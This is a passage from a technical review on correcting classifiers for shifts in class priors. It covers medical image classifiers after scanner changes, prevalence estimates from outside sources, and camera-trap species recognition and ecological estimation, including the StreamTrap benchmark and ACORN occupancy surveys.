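| Cut-off chosen with target labels | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.842 |

UPA helped when the prevalence was close to that of the training scanners and made results worse when it was not. EM and BBSE, which estimate the new prevalence and correct for it, made results worse in every column. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but the network flagged only 21% because the scanner had lowered the network's scores. BBSE estimated the share at 8% and EM at 9%. Correcting for these estimates lowered the probabilities further, although they needed to be raised.

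UPA assumes that the scanner caused every change in the scores, while EM and BBSE assume that prevalence did. Prevalence estimates from EM and BBSE can therefore be reliable under label shift but badly wrong after a change of equipment. Calibrating EM on images from the old scanners did not help.

The method in the fifth row avoids both assumptions by using a larger network, which is more robust but too slow for routine use, to classify a small sample of the new images. It then adds one offset to the small network's scores so that the two networks' predictions agree as closely as possible. In the table, this worked almost as well as choosing the cut-off with target labels. It depends on the larger network having a good cut-off, and one of the four larger networks that Gao and colleagues tried did not have one. The larger network's predictions are also an unreliable measure of prevalence.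 On the scanner where 35% of the cells were dividing, it flagged 47%.

All of these studies used stored images, and none followed a classifier in routine use through a real change in prevalence. To distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the images, a hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for both flagged and cleared patients. In breast screening, it would get these only after the classifier had processed the images.

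### Prevalence figures from outside the images

A new scanner can distort any prevalence estimate based on the classifier's scores, so a figure from another source is valuable. Godau and colleagues suggest medical records and epidemiological research. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a web application that uses outside figures for a different problem, predicting antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready. Hospitals can enter their own resistance rate, for example from their summaries of which drugs work against local bacteria, and the application adjusts its predictions by the usual prior correction.

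A prevalence figure from an outside source has to describe the same population and use the same unit as the classifier's inputs. The prevalence of thyroid cancer among all adults would be far too low for patients whom doctors have referred for a scan. A national malaria rate would be unsuitable for the malaria classifier because it gives the share of people who are infected, not the share of cells.

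The classifier can also bias hospital records. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients are ill, and the clinic gives follow-up tests only to flagged patients. Of the tested patients, 33% would be ill. If the clinic instead counted every cleared patient as healthy, its records would show a prevalence of 9%, because they would leave out the cases that the classifier missed.

Testing a random sample of patients avoids this bias. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a labelled pilot sample and adds the same offset b to every patient's log-odds, choosing b so that

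average corrected probability in the sample = share of the sample with the disease

In the clinic, under label shift and with an accurate sample, this method gives the same risks as Bayes' rule, 33% and 1%, without requiring the source prevalence. If a new scanner has also changed the scores, the average risk in the sample will still be right, but individual patients' risks may be wrong.

Estimating prevalence from observed outcomes can be slow and can require many patients. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient has a medical event within two years, take too long to observe for the correction to keep up with changes in prevalence. For a disease with a prevalence of 1%, the clinic would need to test about 1,600 patients to estimate the prevalence with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points.

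The prevalence estimate used for recalibration does not have to be exact. Godau and colleagues repeated their experiments with slightly wrong prevalences, and recalibration still worked well. Large errors matter more. If the clinic believed that prevalence was 20% when it was really 10%, it would put a flagged patient's risk at 53% instead of 33%.

A reliable outside estimate of prevalence also makes UPA usable when prevalence has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the old reference images to the new prevalence before aligning the scores. If the clinic bought a new scanner and knew from a survey that prevalence was now 10%, it would resample its old images to 10%. The classifier flags 27% of those, so UPA would adjust the new scores until the classifier flagged 27% of the new images instead of 55%.

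The same calculation can help check whether the images have changed. If the classifier flags 41% of a large sample instead of the expected 27%, and the survey is right, the label shift assumption has failed and correcting the prior alone will not fix the classifier. A share of 27% would be weaker evidence that the images are unchanged, because a new scanner could add equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms.

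## Camera traps observed over months and years

Camera trap archives contain real changes in class priors, which the resampled medical archives only simulated. A camera trap is a camera fixed in one place that takes pictures when a passing animal triggers its sensor. Over a year, herds arrive and leave, so the share of images showing each species changes. Vegetation, weather and light also change how images of each species look, so the result is mixed shift. Because the images have recorded dates and places, researchers can train a classifier on one period and test it on the next.

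### Moving to new cameras

Most earlier studies tested whether a classifier trained at some cameras would work at others. The iWildCam competitions are the best-known example. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a training set of 203,314 images from 323 locations and a test set of 60,214 images from 91 other locations. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks for real-world shifts, also tests camera-trap classifiers on unfamiliar cameras.

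A new camera changes the background, the equipment and the mix of species all at once, so a drop in accuracy has no single explanation. The competition was easier than real use in one respect, because Beery and colleagues removed images of species that appeared only in the test set. Every target class therefore also occurred in the source, as most estimators of class priors require, whereas a new nature reserve may contain species that the source lacks.

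### Testing on the following month

An ecologist who already has a camera in place wants to know whether the classifier will still work there next month. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, built a benchmark called StreamTrap to study this. It covers 546 cameras from 17 public datasets, each with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months. The test works as follows:

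1. Divide each camera's images into 30-day intervals, merging any interval that has fewer than 200 images with a neighbouring one.
2. Split each interval into training and test images, with equal numbers of each species in the test set. Keep images from the same burst together, because they are nearly identical.
3. Train on the labelled training images from all intervals so far.
4. Test on the next interval, and repeat.

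The score is the balanced accuracy in each interval, averaged over the intervals.

Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, a relative of CLIP that was trained on biological data and can recognise more than 800,000 species. They gave it a list of the species expected at each camera. Without adaptation, it exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but scored only 50 to 80% at 162 others. It averaged 84.3%, compared with 72.3% for ordinary CLIP. The model's confidence on unlabelled images was only moderately correlated with its accuracy, so an ecologist could not rely on it to predict how accurate the model would be at a new camera.

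The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on the camera's own labelled images. Jeon and colleagues studied this closely at 20 cameras, chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies:

| Model | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, no adaptation | 75.8% |
| Naive fine-tuning on past intervals | 53.2% |
| Improved recipe on past intervals | 82.2% |
| Improved recipe on all intervals, including future ones | 90.4% |

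Naive fine-tuning made the model worse at every one of the 20 cameras. At one of them, accuracy fell from 66% to 11%.

### Why fine-tuning failed

One cause is imbalanced training data. At a typical StreamTrap camera, the two most common species account for about 71% of the images, or around 4,500 between them, while the two rarest have around 49. A model trained on such data learns to favour the common species, and balanced accuracy penalises this heavily.

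The other cause is change over time. Jeon and colleagues measure changes in the species mix with what they call the Temporal Class Distribution Shift:

TCDS = 1/(n − 1) · Σⱼ Σ_c |pⱼ(c) − pⱼ₊₁(c)|

Here pⱼ(c) is the share of species c in interval j, n is the number of intervals, and the first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring intervals. The measure is 0 if the mix never changes and 2 if no species ever appears in two consecutive intervals. One example camera has a value of 0.77 and another has 0.12. Half the value is the average share of images that would have to show a different species to turn one month's mix into the next, which is 39% at the first camera and 6% at the second.

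Some of the measured change is noise. If two species were always equally common, and each interval had 200 images in 20 bursts of ten, with one species per burst, the measure would still average about 0.25. It also doesn't account for how the images look, so it tracks changes in the class priors but cannot show whether label shift holds.

Jeon and colleagues also trained models on images from all of a camera's intervals to find out how much of the difficulty came from change over time. Naive fine-tuning still did worse than no adaptation at 214 of the 546 cameras, so imbalance and scarce data hurt performance even without a gap in time.

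### The improved recipe

The first step of the two-part recipe is to train the model with balanced softmax, the loss used for SADE's uniform expert. This fits the model's scores to a target distribution in which all species are equally common.

The second part is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains only small additional matrices. This helps preserve what the model learned from its much larger original training set.

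Neither balanced softmax nor LoRA made much difference alone. In a test on 20 cameras with training images from all intervals, ordinary fine-tuning reached 85.9%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two combined 90.3%.

When the model had to predict the next interval, the recipe helped most where BioCLIP 2 was weakest. It raised accuracy by an average of 16 points at the eight cameras with the lowest starting accuracy. At five of the other twelve, accuracy was 1 to 7 points lower than with no adaptation. Across the 116 cameras with complete results, the average gain was less than 4 points (from about 79% to 83%), compared with more than 6 at the original 20.

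In the first table, the model trained on all intervals did a further 8 points better. Jeon and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to shifts between intervals. But that model also trained on more images, especially compared with the early versions of the other model, so the shifts probably account for only part of the gap.

### Logit calibration and other corrections

Balanced softmax does not help a species that has no training images yet. The species has a training prior of zero, so it drops out of the loss, and training can still push other species' scores above its score. **Logit calibration** adds a fixed amount γ to the score of every absent or rare species before the model picks the highest-scoring one. It is cruder than logit adjustment, a related method that gives each class its own correction.

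Jeon and colleagues tested this and two other corrections at 50 more cameras. One, weight interpolation, averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. The other, model selection, chooses from all the versions trained so far, because next month may look more like an earlier season than like the last few weeks.

| Model | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recipe alone | 79.8% |
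| With logit calibration | 83.7% |
| With weight interpolation | 83.2% |
| With model selection | 86.1% |
| Recipe on all intervals | 87.0% |

These gains are upper limits, because Jeon and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the test images. This inflates the gain from model selection most, since the version that scores best out of many on a small test set does so partly by chance. An ecologist would have to choose γ before seeing the next month's labels, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to do that.

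It is also hard to know when to update the model. Jeon and colleagues collected cases from 80 cameras. Updating improved accuracy on the next interval in half of them and reduced it in the other half. Always making the right choice would have given 87.8% accuracy, and choosing at random gave 77.4%. Two rules based on unlabelled images, one using the model's confidence and the other the distance between new and old image features, gave 75.9% and 76.4%. As with the chest X-rays, detecting a change in the images did not show whether the change was harmful.

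### What balanced test sets leave out

StreamTrap measures how much harm skewed training data does, but it is a poor test of the value of knowing the new class priors. If 95% of next month's images were of zebras, a classifier adjusted for that prior would label most doubtful images "zebra" and make fewer mistakes overall. Its score on StreamTrap would probably fall, though, because the test set has the same number of images of each species.

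Labels also arrive after every interval, so the ecologist can calculate the past priors by counting species, and only the next month's are uncertain. At a camera where 39% of the mix changes from month to month, last month's priors would be a poor guess. The original archives preserve the natural species frequencies, so researchers could test BBSE or the EM algorithm on them. StreamTrap includes no such test. Such a test would be difficult because some intervals have only about 200 images, far fewer than the online estimator needed to settle on CIFAR-100.

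One of the additional experiments shows the value of prior knowledge. A list of local species is a crude class prior, since it gives every other species a probability of zero. At ten cameras, BioCLIP 2 scored 82.5% with the local list and 37.8% when it chose among all 1,096 classes in StreamTrap. The score of the model fine-tuned on past intervals fell much less, from 83.7% to 76.7%, presumably because it had already learned from its training images which species were likely.

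The main results also exclude species with fewer than ten images in an interval, although conservationists may care about these species most. When Jeon and colleagues added them to the test sets at the same ten cameras, the score of the model trained on all intervals fell from 88.3% to 66.8%, below the unadapted model's 73.1%. They suspect the trained model had adapted too closely to the common species.

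### Class shares as ecological estimates

Many ecologists label camera-trap images to estimate how many animals there are or where they live. Each species' share of the images is close to what they want to know, but it can differ from the species' share of the animals. In Candid Critters, a camera-trap project in North Carolina, 56% of the 2.2 million wildlife images showed white-tailed deer. The cameras took five photographs per trigger and triggered again if the animal was still there, so one deer that lingered could appear in dozens of images.

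Counting animals in the images is difficult too. In iWildCam 2021, Beery and colleagues tried adding up all the animals detected in a burst, which counts the same animal repeatedly. The error was more than four times that of always predicting zero. Animals' reactions to the camera can also bias population estimates. *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models* (2025) describes a method for estimating chimpanzee numbers that requires removing videos that show such reactions. A classifier missed some of these videos, so the estimated population was higher than when an expert removed the videos.

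A common shortcut is to discard images on which the classifier has low confidence and count the rest. This can distort the results if, for example, animals in one habitat are harder to recognise. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (Cohen, Schliep and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the classifier's confidences with labels from human experts. It estimates what share of deer are in each of five states of health, from very thin to plump, and how these shares depend on habitat.

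Their model assumes that deer in the same condition receive confidences from the same distribution wherever they live, except that its spread can vary. This is close to the label shift assumption, with class priors that depend on the habitat. Under this assumption, the confidences do not have to be calibrated. In simulations with a real habitat effect, the model's 95% intervals contained the effect's true size 90 to 99% of the time, compared with 71 to 90% for a simpler model that discarded low confidences. Human labels added little, but the simulated confidences followed the distribution that the model assumed.

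On the real images, the combined model showed deer in better condition in green, open habitats, where the simpler model showed no clear effect. The combined model also showed poorer condition in green forests. If forest light made deer look thinner to the classifier, that error could appear in the results as a real difference in health. The analysis had only 92 human labels for 104,464 images, too few to check whether the classifier's errors differed between habitats.

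**Occupancy** is the probability that a species is present at a site, whether or not the camera has photographed it. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, estimate it with a method called ACORN. Suppose that a site has a 20% chance of being home to leopards, and that a camera at an occupied site photographs one on 10% of days. One day's images get a score that is 20 times as likely if they include a leopard as if they do not. If the site is occupied, the chance that they do include one is

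0.1 × 20 / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9) = 69%

This is the usual prior correction, with the daily detection rate as the class prior. The score is also 2.9 times as likely at an occupied site as at an empty one (0.1 × 20 + 0.9), which raises the chance that leopards live at the site from 20% to 42%.

ACORN then chooses which days an expert should check, favouring those expected to most reduce uncertainty about the ecological results. Haucke and colleagues tested it on the 25 most common species in iWildCam 2022 and compared its results with those of a model that used every label. For a typical species, the estimated occupancy came within 5 percentage points of the fully labelled result, averaged over sites, after an expert had checked 50 days of images, each from a single camera. Reaching the same accuracy took 125 days of images when the expert checked the highest-scoring days first, and 375 when the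 expert checked random days. Haucke and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 3.5 hours per species instead of 125 hours.

The label shift assumption also failed in the tests. For most species, images labeled as not showing the animal got higher scores at sites where it lived than at sites where it probably did not. Some of these images may have been mislabeled, and the classifier may also have been biased. An earlier method estimated the score distributions and the occupancy together, so differences between sites could distort its estimates of the score distributions. ACORN estimates the score distributions first and keeps them fixed when fitting the occupancy model. This made the early estimates more accurate, but ACORN still uses the same score distributions at every site.
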